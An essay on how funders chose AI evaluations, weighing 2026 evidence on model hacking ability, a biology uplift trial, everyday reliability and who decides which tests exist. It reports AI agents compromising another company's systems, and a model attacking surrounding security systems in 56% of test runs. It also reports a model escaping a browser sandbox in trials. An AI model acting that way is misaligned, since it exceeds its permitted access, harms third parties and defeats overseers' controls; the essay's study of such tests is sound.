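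In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials run by experts, it also escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

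OpenAI restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities and delayed parts of its development and release while it improved the safeguards. Defenders of early testing hoped for decisions like these. However, OpenAI built the model, ran the tests and judged the results. It had also paused some training for two weeks because its agents had compromised another company's systems in a real incident.

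Independent evidence followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no planted attack route. Both Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

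AISI turned off the models' safeguards for this test. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond, and one important Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. And taking over one company's network would be far less harmful than the extreme outcomes Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

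Attacks on real organisations have been less sophisticated. In late November hackers forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions, to take some services offline. The department found no evidence that personal details had been compromised, and payments continued as normal, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this was not a forensic finding.

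IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the agency thinks these attacks exploited old weaknesses and gave criminals no new abilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A test of whether a model can invent a new exploit would not measure that change, so even a funder who was right to worry about hacking might have paid for the wrong test.

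### Biology

The biology evidence calls for more caution. Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming that 18.8% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI as well. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, which was not a significant difference.

The trial could still have missed a useful amount of help, since it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Modest help therefore looks more likely than none, at least from the models of mid-2025. The participants had materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or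 build.

Results from written tests are more alarming. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on 322 difficult virology questions, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. These results are compatible with the trial, because a novice can have a good protocol and still ruin the cells. Someone who saw only the written tests would probably overestimate the danger from novices.

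### Harm in ordinary use

Evidence about social harm has a different weakness. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and nonconsensual sexual images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. These harms are certainly happening, unlike an AI-assisted pandemic, but without that data it is hard to judge how much they should weigh against a possible catastrophe.

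A critic could reasonably answer that more funding would have provided the missing numbers. To get them, researchers would need surveys of victims, complaint records and access to companies' logs, rather than another set of written questions about stereotypes. This is a stronger argument for funding studies of AI in use, which Open Philanthropy's companion call allowed but gave little money, than for funding bias benchmarks.

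The biology trial also provides some of the most detailed evidence on everyday reliability. Hong and colleagues recorded how novices used leading models for practical work. The models often supplied the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. By the end, the AI users found the models less helpful than they had in the second week.

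One of the trial's authors, Joe Torres, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later study of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, also found frequent incorrect advice. A mistake that stops a would-be attacker would also waste a week of an honest student's work. The trial can't show how often such mistakes happen in offices or hospitals, but it gave reliability researchers useful data even though its funders were mainly interested in biosecurity.

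After its agents' incident with the other company's systems, OpenAI built a simulation to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is another behaviour that concerns both sides, since a business would call it unreliable and a safety researcher would call it a loss of control. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call probably would not have funded such a test, because it excluded measurements of how models tend to behave. The tilt toward measuring what models can do may therefore have been a worse mistake than the tilt toward catastrophic risk.

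### The trouble with hindsight

A danger can arrive as predicted even if the tests meant to warn of it were poor, so the hacking results of 2026 do not by themselves show that funders chose well in 2023. OpenAI based its Critical rating on newer tests and expert assessments, and AISI spent five months building its simulated network because models had outgrown the older tests. Crediting the hacking grants would require evidence that the tests they paid for changed a decision before then or made the later tests better. The British and American institutes used Cybench in 2024, which helps the case but does not show that they acted on the results.

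A funder would also not have been wrong to test for a danger that never came, since the results can still improve estimates of the risk. METR says that the biology trial surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates somewhat. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and came much closer to answering whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. The virology questions cost an estimated $0.4 million. Benchmarks have the advantage that anyone can rerun them on a new model, whereas four leading models came out while the trial was under way.

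A fairer judgement would rest on what people could have known at the time, and their forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Experts overestimated AI in the biology trial, where they expected it to more than double the success rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve its new network, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. People who can't tell which danger will come first have good reason to pay for several kinds of test. That supports funding tests for both hacking and biology, as well as some work on harms that aren't on the catastrophic list.

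### Who should choose?

Some critics would object to the grants even if every one had been well chosen. Lazar and Nelson asked on whose terms AI should be made safe, and Ahmed worried about researchers who don't know what their funders believe. They weren't discussing evaluation grants, but their concerns together suggest an argument about legitimacy. AI affects nearly everyone, and governments learn about it partly through tests. If a few donors decide which tests exist, they also influence what governments look for, and the people exposed to the risks have no say. The argument is strongest where public bodies adopt tests that a donor funded, as they did with Cybench.

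The usual reply is that private funders may choose their own causes. The public didn't choose the Ford Foundation's priorities either, and a rule that donors must follow public opinion would restrict grants for racial justice as much as grants for biosecurity. If funders had waited for a public mandate, the tests also might not have been ready in time.

This is a good defence of a donor's right to spend its money as it chooses, but it doesn't cover a government's decision to rely on the results. Officials who use donated tests of AI hacking have a duty to ask what those tests leave out and to pay for tests that fill the gaps. The legitimacy argument therefore supports public funding and open disclosure more than it supports requiring each donor to balance its portfolio.

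It is also unclear what the public would choose. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, so a vote might well favour social-impact testing. But Bengio and colleagues narrowed their government-backed review to emerging risks after extensive consultation, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gave only technical feedback and the writers had full control of the content, so the decision was hardly democratic, but a small group of donors didn't make it either.

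Elected governments don't reliably protect research on social harm. The National Science Foundation cancelled grants on diversity and misinformation in 2025, under an elected American administration. Anyone who thinks those cuts were wrong needs a reason besides the lack of a mandate, such as the harm the research would have prevented.
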